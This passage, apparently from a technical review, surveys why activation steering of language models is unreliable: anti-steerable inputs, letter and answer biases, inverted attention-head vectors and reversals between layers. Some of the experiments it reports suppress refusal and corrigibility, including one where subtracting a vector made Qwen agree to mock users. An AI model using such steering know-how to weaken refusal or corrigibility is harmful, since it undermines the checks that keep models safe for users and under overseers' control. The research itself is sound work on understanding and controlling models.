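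The slopes varied widely within every data set, and some were negative in each. In several data sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. A new layer search on the worst data sets nearly always gave the same layer as before, so the choice of layer was not the cause. Azizi and colleagues later summarised the finding as 30–50% of inputs being anti-steerable, but a single range is misleading because the share depends heavily on the behaviour.

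A share close to half is also less striking than it sounds, because a random vector should lower the log-odds of the target answer on about half of the questions in a balanced test. The share also counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 2. But in some data sets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which means the vector had a consistent effect in the wrong direction on a whole group of questions.

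### Biases towards a letter or a word

Tan and colleagues suspected that these vectors had picked up something other than the behaviour, so they looked at how the questions presented the target answer. In some data sets, steering worked much better when the target answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", which they called a steerability bias. The vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better towards B, while the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better towards A. Neither letter had a general advantage, but "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No".

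The bias appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the examples used to build the vectors. Balancing stops the letter from dominating the average difference, but it can't make the model respond equally strongly to the vector in both cases.

Language models also have a more familiar bias toward one answer letter, whatever the question. This bias raises the letter's log-odds both with and without steering, so it largely cancels in the difference between the two. A steerability bias affects the difference itself, so recalibrating the model's answer probabilities doesn't remove it.

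In some data sets, the letter and the word together explained much of the variation between questions. In others, they left most of it unexplained, and Tan and colleagues think there are probably more biases of this kind to find.

### Seven ways to write the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether the vectors were unreliable because the examples used to build them were poor. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice data sets from the same collection. Standard CAA examples end with an answer letter. Braun and colleagues also tried an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five sample questions whose answers showed or avoided it. Using one, two or all three gives seven prompt types. They built a vector for each prompt type and data set, and tested it on 500 plain questions.

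They counted a question as anti-steerable if a coefficient of 1 lowered its log-odds below the unsteered value. Tan and colleagues instead used the sign of a fitted slope, and the two methods can disagree, as the sycophancy results for Llama 2 13B Chat showed.

All seven prompt types raised the log-odds on average, and none was clearly the best. But each type lowered the log-odds on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. In individual data sets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

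In Braun's master's thesis, the six most steerable behaviours had an average effect between 2.12 and 3.15 log-odds, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions were anti-steerable. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and the average effect was negative with some prompt types, so its sign depended on how the experimenter had written the examples. This is weak evidence for a real flip, though, because chance can easily change the sign of an average when the questions split so evenly.

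The seven prompt types also produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour. Even so, a behaviour that was hard to steer with one prompt type was usually hard to steer with the others, and the correlation across data sets was above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and those between the vectors built from the five sample questions alone and many of the others were negative. It therefore seems that the number of anti-steerable questions depends mostly on the behaviour, but that the vector also affects which questions they are.

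Tan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing models. The average steerability of data sets in Llama had a rank correlation of 0.77 with their average steerability in Qwen, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

Newer models have the same problem. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, used ten data sets from the collection on four Llama models. Ordinary steering worked in the intended direction on 79% of prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and 71% in Llama 2 7B, but only 53% in Llama 3 8B and 50% in Llama 3.2 1B. A method that chooses a separate coefficient for each prompt raised these figures to between 62% and 94%. It tries several coefficients and measures the change each one causes, so some of the gain may come from choosing after seeing the result.

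### Why scattered differences make a vector unreliable

Braun found that a CAA vector is more reliable when the differences between the paired examples point in similar directions. A small example with four pairs shows a possible reason. The two sets of differences below have the same lengths, but in the second set, the first entry has the opposite sign in two of the differences.

| | Consistent pairs | Scattered pairs |
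|---|---|---|
| Differences d | (3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 2), (2, −2) | (3, 1), (3, −1), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) |
| Steering vector v | (2.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Dot products d·v | 7.5, 7.5, 5, 5 | 1.5, 1.5, −1, −1 |
| Average of d·v | 6.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose that an input moves towards the behaviour when the steering vector v has a positive dot product with that input's own difference d. The first vector then works on all four inputs, while the second works on two and has the opposite effect on the other two. The second vector's average dot product is still positive, because the average of d·v over the pairs equals v·v, the squared length of v. On this measure, a difference of means always has the right sign on average over its own examples, even if many of their differences point the opposite way.

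Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector within a data set. Across the 36 data sets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. The vectors for the more steerable behaviours also reached a stable direction with fewer examples.

The differences partly cancel out when they are averaged, so the steering vector is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a data set have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio. That is about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable.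 Even for the most steerable behaviours, then, the difference for a typical pair points well away from the steering vector.

Braun treats steerability bias as an example of this scatter. If the differences for "Yes" questions point one way and those for "No" questions another, their average may work for one group and fail for the other. This would also explain why rewriting the examples helps little. A new prompt type gives a different average, but one fixed vector can't match directions that vary from question to question.

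Low agreement doesn't prove that the vector will work backwards on some inputs. Each difference could be the steering vector plus a perpendicular component three times as long, such as information about the question's topic. Its cosine with the vector would then be only 0.32, but every dot product with the vector would be positive. Braun also points out that the result is a correlation. Agreement and reliable steering may both occur because the model represents some behaviours along a single direction and others in a more complicated way.

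*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship in free text for a cruder measure, the distance between the positive and negative examples. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 personas, traits and styles, and compared this distance with the average score that a judge gave the steered answers. The correlation was −0.045, practically zero. But the distance between two groups is weak evidence of whether the individual pairs agree, and a high score for a trait doesn't show how much of it came from steering. The result is a reason for caution against using a vector's length to predict its success, but it leaves Braun's measure untested in free text.

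### When the mix of inputs changes

The earlier example with slopes of +1 and −1 showed that an average can flip when only the mix of inputs changes. A modest change is enough. If the anti-steerable share rises from 40% to 55%, the average falls from +0.2 to

0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.1.

With 500 inputs in each set, the standard error would be about 0.045, so both averages would clearly differ from zero and this would count as a polarity flip.

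The same thing can happen between two models tested on identical questions. If the vector's effect changes from +1 in the old model to −1 in the new one on 15% of the questions, the average effect falls from +0.2 to −0.1. The vector still moves every question by 1, and it moves 85% of them in the same direction as before. But a researcher who saw only the two averages might look for a reversal of the whole concept inside the new model.

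A steerability bias could easily produce such a flip. For example, a vector might add 1.5 to the log-odds when the target answer is "Yes" and subtract 0.5 when it is "No". Its average effect would be +0.5 in a balanced test, but −0.1 if only a fifth of the target answers were "Yes".

If a vector adds a on some inputs and subtracts b on the rest, its average effect turns negative once the anti-steerable share exceeds a/(a + b), which is one half when the two effects are equally large. Braun's most steerable behaviours, with at most 22.5% of questions anti-steerable, are far below this threshold, while the least steerable have already reached it. Flips caused by a changing mix of inputs should therefore be most common for vectors whose average effect was already weak. Reporting the anti-steerable share next to the average would show which vectors are at risk of flipping.

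Tan and colleagues tested one realistic change of inputs by adding an instruction to the prompt that told the model to have the trait or not to have it, for example "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They built vectors under one prompt and used them under another. The data sets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the original and the changed prompts in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The correlations only compare the order of the data sets, so we can't tell from them how many averages changed sign.

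The vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although the rank correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is a drawback for using steering as a safeguard, because a safeguard matters most when a prompt has made the model behave unusually.

### Is this only a problem with multiple-choice tests?

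Nearly all the evidence on anti-steerable inputs comes from the log-odds of a single answer token. A bias towards the letter B has no obvious counterpart in an essay or a conversation, so the share of anti-steerable inputs might be lower there. Tan and colleagues accept that free text matters most. They relied on earlier findings that multiple-choice and free-text tests usually agree, and that a model which starts its answer with a letter usually continues with text that matches it.

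The best evidence on free text comes from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), which steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors for sentiment, readability and topic changed the summaries in the intended direction on average. Toxicity hardly appeared until the coefficient reached about 2, and by then the quality of the text had fallen sharply. These results suggest that, for broad features of style and content, the average effect of steering usually has the right sign outside multiple-choice tests too. But sentiment may be an easier target than power-seeking or myopia, so the results are not directly comparable with those from the earlier data sets.

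The average can shift in the intended direction even if many individual summaries shift the other way. When the smallest Llama model summarised news articles, the average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at a coefficient of 2. The spread between summaries was about 0.5 both without steering and at a coefficient of 1, but 0.1 at a coefficient of 2.

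If the scores follow a normal distribution and the spread is a standard deviation, these figures give a rough estimate of the share of summaries that became more negative. At a coefficient of 1, the share would be about 35% if an article's steered and unsteered scores were uncorrelated, and about 19% if their correlation were 0.8. At a coefficient of 2, it would be only 2–4%. So at moderate strength, the results are compatible with a share of reversals close to that in multiple-choice tests, but also with a much smaller one.

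One lower score doesn't make an article anti-steerable, because a model that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes write a gloomier summary without any steering. To count anti-steerable articles directly, an experimenter would have to generate several summaries of each article with the vector and several without it, then compare the two averages for that article.

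## Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Torop and colleagues describe vectors that detect a concept very well but, on average, make the model show less of it when added. Most of their examples come from single attention heads, where inference-time intervention (ITI) steers. These vectors differ from anti-steerable inputs, which are exceptions to a vector's average effect.

### One sign for every head

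Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers.

To use that information, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They took the most accurate heads and changed the output x of each one to

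x + ασθ

where θ is the head's "truthful" direction and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. The coefficient α is positive and the same for all the chosen heads. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

ITI therefore selects heads by how well they detect truth and pushes them all with the same sign. If a few heads have the opposite effect, they cancel part of the others' effect, but the total can still be positive. We can infer the sign of the total effect from the Alpaca result, but not the sign of each head's effect.

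### Three conditions

For each head, Torop and colleagues computed μ, the difference of means for that head's outputs. They then steered that head alone by adding αμ to its output at every token. The vector μ counts as an inverted steering vector if it meets three conditions.

A direction that detects a concept but suppresses it must have a high AUC and a large effect opposite to the intended one, and its response curve must fall with almost every increase in the coefficient. Torop and colleagues measure this last property with the Spearman correlation between the coefficient and the behaviour, which compares only their rank orders. The correlation is −1 if every increase in the coefficient lowers the behaviour.

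The third condition helps exclude vectors that merely damage the output at high strength. Such damage would usually lower the behaviour whether the vector is added or subtracted, while an inverted vector lowers the behaviour when added and raises it when subtracted.

### The search

The search covered five concepts (refusal, myopia, wealth-seeking, truthfulness and corrigibility) in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The corrigibility questions ask whether the model would agree to become less helpful, harmless or honest, so a high score is undesirable. Torop and colleagues built each vector from 49 to 150 multiple-choice questions and kept only heads with an AUC above 0.85 on a second set of questions. They lowered the threshold to 0.8 for truthfulness, and raised both thresholds by 0.05 for Qwen to save computing time.

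They steered each remaining head with 42 coefficients between −200 and 200 and measured the behaviour from the logits of the answer letters. They discarded any coefficient that produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model, or that made the model choose the same letter more than 80% of the time. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they then selected the three vectors with the largest effects from each group, inverted and ordinary, and tested all 90 on new questions.

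One of the clearest cases is a wealth-seeking head in Qwen. Its vector detected wealth-seeking answers very well, with an AUC of 0.97. But the more of the vector Torop and colleagues added, the less wealth-seeking the model became, with a Spearman correlation of exactly −1 across the usable coefficients.

Some vectors also have inverted effects on free-text answers. In one example, Qwen was asked whether it consented to poking fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions, as its developers would like. Unsteered Qwen declined politely, and the judge gave it the lowest corrigibility score, 1 out of 4. Subtracting a single head's corrigibility vector (coefficient −30) made Qwen agree, and it scored 3. In Gemma, adding a head's wealth-seeking vector (coefficient 30) changed the answer from an enthusiastic plan to pursue wealth to a statement that an AI has no such desires.

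### How common are inverted heads?

The 45 inverted vectors are the strongest three from each search, so they prove that such vectors exist in all 15 pairs but can't tell us how common they are. For Gemma, however, Torop and colleagues also counted all the candidates. There were 529 across the five concepts, and a head could be a candidate for more than one concept. They required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction and tried three thresholds for the size of the effect:

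| Minimum effect score | Inverted | Working as intended | Inverted share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 95 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 52 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 32 | 40% |

About 16% of the candidates were inverted in this way at the lowest threshold and 4% at the highest. Roughly two thirds had effects too weak or too irregular to classify.

The 47% in the last column is more surprising. If a head's AUC carried no information about the sign of its effect, about half of the 180 heads with a strong, steady effect would be inverted, and chance could easily produce a share of 47%. A developer who chose a head in Gemma for its high AUC, and knew its effect was strong, would still have little idea whether to add or subtract its vector.

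These counts come from one model, on the same questions that Torop and colleagues used to select the vectors. The questions are multiple-choice, so a vector can track an answer's letter instead of the answer's meaning. Steady curves and a limit on how often the model may choose one letter make that less likely, but swapping the labels would test it more directly.

### Predicting the sign without generating text

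Testing every head at many coefficients on free-text answers takes a lot of work, because the model has to write each answer and a judge has to score it. Torop and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of inversion inside the model. Pushing a head along μ makes its output look as though the concept were present. They checked whether this push shifts later heads that detect the same concept towards presence or absence.

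Suppose that a later head has its own difference of means, m. Let x(q) be its output at the last token of a question q, before the model has written anything, and let x_α(q) be its output at the same token when the earlier head is steered with coefficient α. Two numbers describe what happens:

S(q) = x(q)·m

X_α(q) = (x_α(q) − x(q))·m

S is the later head's ordinary score for the concept, and X_α is the change in that score caused by steering. Dividing the average change by the ordinary spread of the scores gives the inner-product response:

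κ_α = mean of X_α / standard deviation of S

A value of −0.5 means that steering moved the later head half a standard deviation towards absence.

For example, let m = (2, 1), and let the later head's unsteered outputs on three questions be (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The scores S are 2, 5 and 8, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose that steering with a coefficient of 1 changes the outputs by (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1.5). The scores then change by −1, −2 and −1.5, an average of −1.5, so κ₁ is −0.5. Repeating this for other coefficients might give:

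| Coefficient α | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| Inner-product response κ | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The next step is to fit a straight line to the responses. Its slope is the representation response:

Γ = covariance of α and κ_α / variance of α

The coefficients in the table average zero, so the slope is the sum of ακ divided by the sum of α², which is −5.1/10, or −0.51. The later head moves about half a standard deviation towards absence for each unit increase in the coefficient.

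The last step is to average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well, usually those with an AUC of at least 0.85. Torop and colleagues call the result the spoof score, because steering fakes the concept's presence at the earlier head. If two other later heads had slopes of −0.20 and 0.11, the spoof score would be

(−0.51 − 0.20 + 0.11)/3 = −0.20

and its negative sign would predict that the earlier head's vector is inverted.

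The calculation needs only the model's response to the questions. For 128 heads in Gemma, with 21 coefficients and 147 questions, it takes 2.6 hours on one GPU. Torop and colleagues estimate that generating the answers would take 127 hours and that judging them would cost $166. They also proved that the error in κ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. The theorem covers only sampling error, so whether κ predicts behaviour has to be tested by experiment.

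On the 90 selected vectors, the spoof score separated ordinary from inverted vectors with an AUC of 0.91. A threshold of zero classified 82% of them correctly, leaving about 16 errors. When Torop and colleagues kept only the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUC rose to 0.99. This suggests that the prediction would be less accurate for typical heads, whose effects are weaker.

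### A correlate of the effect

The spoof score predicts the sign, but that doesn't show that the later heads cause the reversal. Steering one head changes the residual stream, and both the later heads and the final logits depend on that stream. The change could therefore shift the later heads towards absence and reduce the behaviour without either effect causing the other.

Some of the later heads may themselves be inverted, which would complicate a simple causal explanation. Moving an inverted head towards absence should promote the behaviour, but the spoof score counts that movement as a sign of suppression.

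An experimenter could determine whether the later detecting heads produce the reversal by steering the earlier head while holding the later heads at their unsteered outputs. If the behaviour still fell, other parts of the model would have to be producing the reversal.

### Flipping the sign

Torop and colleagues used the spoof score to fix ITI. Their version, ITI-RRF (for "representation response flip"), still chooses heads by AUC, but reverses the sign of every head with a negative spoof score. Reversing the sign would not help if a vector lowered the behaviour in both directions, but the steady slope of an inverted vector's curve makes that unlikely.

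They compared the two methods on free-text answers for each of the 15 model-concept pairs, once promoting the concept and once suppressing it. For each method, they searched for the number of heads (from 8 to 128) and the coefficient that worked best while degrading no more than 5% of the answers. They gave degraded answers the worst possible score so that nonsense could not improve either method's result.

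The sign-corrected version did better in 27 of the 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance, since scores vary a lot from question to question. But if the two methods were equally good and the experiments were independent, 27 or more wins would occur only about four times in a million. The experiments are not fully independent, because promotion and suppression use the same vectors, but the overall advantage is still hard to attribute to luck.

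The largest gain, 138% for corrigibility in Gemma, is partly due to how badly ordinary ITI did. The search chose coefficients of 0.25 for promotion and −0.25 for suppression, the weakest available. Scores range from 1 to 4, so a 138% rise is possible only if ordinary ITI scored 1.68 or lower, which is below the 1.75 Gemma scored with no steering.

Refusal in Gemma shows how much of the improvement comes from reversing heads and how much from merely leaving them alone. Torop and colleagues added a third method, which sets the coefficient of every head with a negative spoof score to zero:

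| Method | Score when promoting refusal | Score when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Ordinary ITI | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Negative heads removed | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Negative heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Ordinary ITI hardly changed refusal in either direction, as one would expect if heads with opposite effects were cancelling each other. Removing the suspect heads had a moderate effect, and reversing them had a larger one. This is better evidence than the classification of the 90 vectors, because it tests whether the heads with negative scores steer free text in the opposite direction to the one intended. However, it covers only one concept in one model.

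The two methods can also use different numbers of heads. For promoting refusal in Gemma, the search selected 16 heads for ordinary ITI and 128 for the corrected version. Torop and colleagues therefore made 180 further comparisons on the validation questions, using the same number of heads for both methods. The corrected version won 147 of them. The median margin was 0.211 when the corrected version won and 0.051 when ordinary ITI won.

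All three exceptions were in Qwen. For promoting truthfulness, ordinary ITI scored 0.91 and the corrected version 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure in suppressing refusal was more serious: ordinary ITI lowered the refusal score from 2.66 to 2.21, whereas the score with the corrected version was 2.72. With 176 test questions, that gap is too large to be chance. Ordinary ITI used eight heads with a strong coefficient of −17.5, so the heads with the highest AUC apparently already had the right sign, at least in their combined effect.

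The choice of later heads may be part of the problem. When Torop and colleagues lowered the AUC limit for later heads from 0.85 to 0.8, the score for suppressing refusal in Qwen improved from 2.72 to 2.44, but it was still worse than with ordinary ITI. The same change worsened the score for promoting corrigibility in Olmo from 2.88 to 2.57. Ten of the twelve scores they rechecked with other limits moved by no more than 0.13, so the repair is fairly stable, but a developer would still have to test the corrected signs on real output.

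The spoof score also helped with Activation Transport, which learns two maps that rescale and shift a head's output instead of adding a fixed vector. One map promotes a concept and the other suppresses it. Torop and colleagues swapped the two maps in heads with negative spoof scores, which improved both promotion and suppression in all three cases they tried. For refusal in Gemma, promotion rose from 2.46 to 3.01. Inversion is therefore unlikely to be specific to adding a difference of means.

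### The same concept in different models

Torop and colleagues studied each concept in three model families, but their experiments cannot show whether a concept's sign changes from one model to another. They extracted new vectors for each model, and a head in Gemma has no counterpart in Qwen or Olmo. Each model had both inverted and ordinary heads for every concept.

The appendices do allow some comparisons. The layer ranges in this table are the narrowest that contain at least 80% of the heads concerned:

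| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 48 | 48 | 32 |
| Inverted heads | 20–24 | 24–29 | 15–17 |
| Ordinary heads | 20–23 | 21–28 | 13–16 |
| Later heads pushed most strongly towards absence by inverted heads | 22–25 | 24–32 | 16–25 |
| Experiments improved by sign correction | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In all three models, the selected inverted heads are near the middle of the network, in much the same layers as the ordinary heads. A developer who steered at a different depth to avoid the inverted heads would also lose the most useful ones. The later heads that respond most strongly are in the layers soon after the inverted heads in Gemma, but are more widely spread in Olmo. Torop and colleagues draw no conclusion from this difference.

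They also found one inverted corrigibility head in Llama 3.1 8B (AUC 0.95, effect score 0.23) and one in Ministral 8B (AUC 0.97, effect score 0.77). Inverted heads thus occur in five model families. It is unknown whether they are more common in some families or in larger models, because the full count exists only for Gemma. The weaker results in Qwen can't be attributed to its size, since it also differs from the others in architecture, training data and the AUC limit used for candidates.

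### Why might a head work against what it detects?

One way for a good detector to go wrong is to rely on noise. Suppose that a concept raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and that the two entries share most of their random variation, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear detector is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. If the readout is g = (1, 2), the slope along the difference of means is +1, but along the best detector it is

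1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.9) = −0.8.

The detector would suppress the concept because of an entry that has nothing to do with it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in the residual streams of three models. They compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is a good reason not to steer with a trained probe, but the result is about which direction steers most strongly, so it doesn't imply a reversal.

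This can't explain the inverted heads, because Torop and colleagues already used differences of means. A more promising explanation is that some heads detect a concept and then suppress it. Suppose that on dangerous requests, earlier parts of a model add 3 to the residual stream along a refusal direction and one head responds by adding −1, while on harmless requests neither adds anything. The head's output then perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, but its difference of means is −1 along the refusal direction. Adding that difference once more on a dangerous request lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the vector works against the concept the head detects.

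The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small detects single words and suppresses them. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the word it attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. But this head is in one of the last layers and affects the model's predictions mostly by changing the logits directly. The inverted heads are in the middle of much larger models, and steering them also shifts later detectors. If they are suppressors, they probably act on a signal that other heads use, well before the model predicts a word.

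Torop and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to remove the earlier refusal signal and check whether the head's opposing output disappears too. If the output remained, it would be more plausible that the head carries information about the concept for some unrelated purpose. Artificially pushing on its output could then have an effect of either sign, and one would expect a nearly even split like the one among Gemma's heads.

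### Inversion in the residual stream

In the refusal example, the residual stream contains both the 3 and the −1, so its difference of means is +2, and adding that difference still promotes refusal. Inversion should therefore be rarer when experimenters steer a layer's full output, as in CAA, than when they steer a single head.

In Gemma, Torop and colleagues found that only four of the 91 layer outputs that detected a concept well met the criteria for inversion at an effect score of 0.1, and none did at 0.3. Nine ordinary vectors reached 0.3, so the layers were not simply hard to steer. The largest reversed effect was 0.25, for refusal at layer 29, and its response curve was less steady, with a Spearman correlation of −0.71. Inverted heads are therefore mainly a problem for ITI and similar methods, at least in this model.

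In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, even though its activations separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUC 1.000). When Galeone and colleagues added the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which should have marked the subject as invented, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

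They built a second direction from the model's output weights, pointing from confident first words such as "The" to cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". It also separated the groups almost perfectly, although it was nearly perpendicular to the difference of means (cosine 0.11). Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, whereas adding the difference of means had the opposite effect.

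Most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition. The vector also came from prompts about real and invented subjects, while the behaviour of interest was refusal. Galeone and colleagues suspect that it captured differences in prompt structure. An inverted head is a stricter case of failure because its vector comes from examples of the behaviour it suppresses.

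## Reversals between layers

A developer who steers with CAA has to choose a layer. Running CAA at layers 10 and 20 of the same model, with the same examples, gives two different vectors, and their effects may have opposite signs.

The vectors differ because the layers in between add to the residual stream:

v₂₀ = v₁₀ + (average addition with the behaviour − average addition without it)

The steering vectors at layers 10 and 20 stay similar if the layers in between add much the same to both kinds of example. If what those layers add depends on the behaviour, the vectors become less similar, and an entry that is positive at layer 10 can be negative at layer 20. The readout also differs, because a push at layer 20 skips the layers that would have processed a push at layer 10. Both g and v in the slope g·v therefore differ between the two layers.

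### A model small enough to check by hand

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) built a tiny model in which the choice of layer reverses the effect of steering. The model reads one of four tokens, and each activation has two entries. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the model replaces negative entries with zero. The examples with the behaviour are split equally between tokens 1 and 2. Of the examples without it, three quarters are token 3 and one quarter are token 4.

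At layer 1, the two means are (1, −8) and (0, −2), so CAA gives the vector (1, −6). At layer 2, where the negative entries have become zero, the means are (1, 8) and (0, 4), and the vector is (1, 4). The second entry changes sign even though the examples are the same.

The behaviour score depends on the activation at layer 2. It rises by 2 for each unit of the first entry. As the second entry grows, the score falls by 0.75 per unit from 0 to 4, stays level up to 12, and then rises by 0.75 per unit. Adding each layer's vector with a coefficient of 1 gives these scores:

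| Token | Activation at layer 1 | Activation at layer 2 | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For token 1, the push at layer 2 gains 2 points through the first entry but loses 3 through the second, which moves from 0 to 4. The push at layer 1 moves the second entry from −32 to −38, but the model sets both values to zero, so only the gain through the first entry remains. For every token, the push raises the score at one layer and lowers it at another.

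If the four tokens are equally common, the average effect is positive at both layers (+0.5 and +2), so there is no polarity flip. But if tokens 1 and 3 made up 90% of the inputs, the average would be +1.7 at layer 1 and −0.4 at layer 2. The example proves only that such a reversal is possible, and it depends on a nonlinear score. Gadgil and colleagues note that if the score were linear in the logits, layer 2 would always be the better choice.

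### The best layer varies between inputs

Gadgil and colleagues then measured how much the best layer varies in real models. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 of the multiple-choice data sets from earlier work on anti-steerable inputs. For each question, they found the layer where the CAA vector had the steepest slope in the intended direction. On average, this layer was 3.8 layers away from the best single layer for the whole data set in Llama, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using each question's own best layer raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

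Those gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer for a question requires knowing which answer is the target. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt and tested it on new questions. In Llama, the share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75.4% at the fixed layer to 84.6% at the predicted layers. At least 9% of the questions must have changed from a negative slope to a positive one when the layer changed, which is good evidence that the sign can differ between layers for a single input. In Qwen, the share rose less, from 83.3% to 85.4%.

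The evidence that average slopes reverse between layers is weaker. For two traits in Qwen, narcissism and openness, the fixed-layer vector had a negative average slope after the experimenters changed the prompt, and steering at the predicted layers made it positive. Since the predicted layer varied from question to question, these results don't compare one layer with another. Gadgil and colleagues also tested Llama on pairs of written answers, one safe and one unsafe, and report that choosing the layer turned a negative average slope into a positive one. But the negative slope was −0.045 with a 95% margin of error of 0.066, so it may well have been zero.

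Researchers can sometimes predict a good layer before steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes 500 difference vectors for each concept at every layer and measures how closely their directions agree. The useful layers varied widely between concepts, but steering worked more often at layers with high agreement. Braun had found a similar link between agreement and reliability when comparing data sets. Early layers seem to be a poor choice in general. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering there had more erratic effects than steering in the middle or late layers.

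### What happens to an early push

A steering vector added at an early layer might turn into the later layer's own steering vector by the time it reaches that layer. Steering at either layer would then have the same effect, and a reversal between them would be hard to explain.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this with vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the vectors one layer at a time to make the model solve more problems, using reinforcement learning rather than contrasting examples. The vectors improved performance at most layers. The researchers then ran the model with and without each vector and recorded how far the residual stream had shifted at every later layer.

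In Qwen, the shift pointed in much the same direction for different tokens one layer after the push, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. This average fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3. The shift's similarity to the vector trained at the later layer soon fell almost to zero, so an early push did not become that layer's vector. At the output of the last layer, the average shifts from most layers were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75. The exception was the vector trained at the last layer, whose shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others and which mainly made the model start its answer with "To".

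Two layers can thus steer through nearly perpendicular directions, but this is not a reversal. Reinforcement learning selected all these vectors for the same benefit, which protects against a wrong sign. The CAA recipe lacks this protection because it doesn't include a check of the vector's effect.

Shih and colleagues added a function vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made in response. In all 14 cases, the effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. Until those late blocks, then, the effect still depended on the added vector itself and not on what the model had computed from it.

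Whether a push lasts through later layers may depend on the model. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a push at layer 16 that was still visible at layer 31. The coefficient that brought the activations closest to a set of target texts was similar at all the layers in between. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word. There, a push at layer 6 faded by the final blocks, where probes gave almost the same readings as without it, except when the push was extreme. None of these experiments found a push that reversed between layers.

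### Sharp and flat directions

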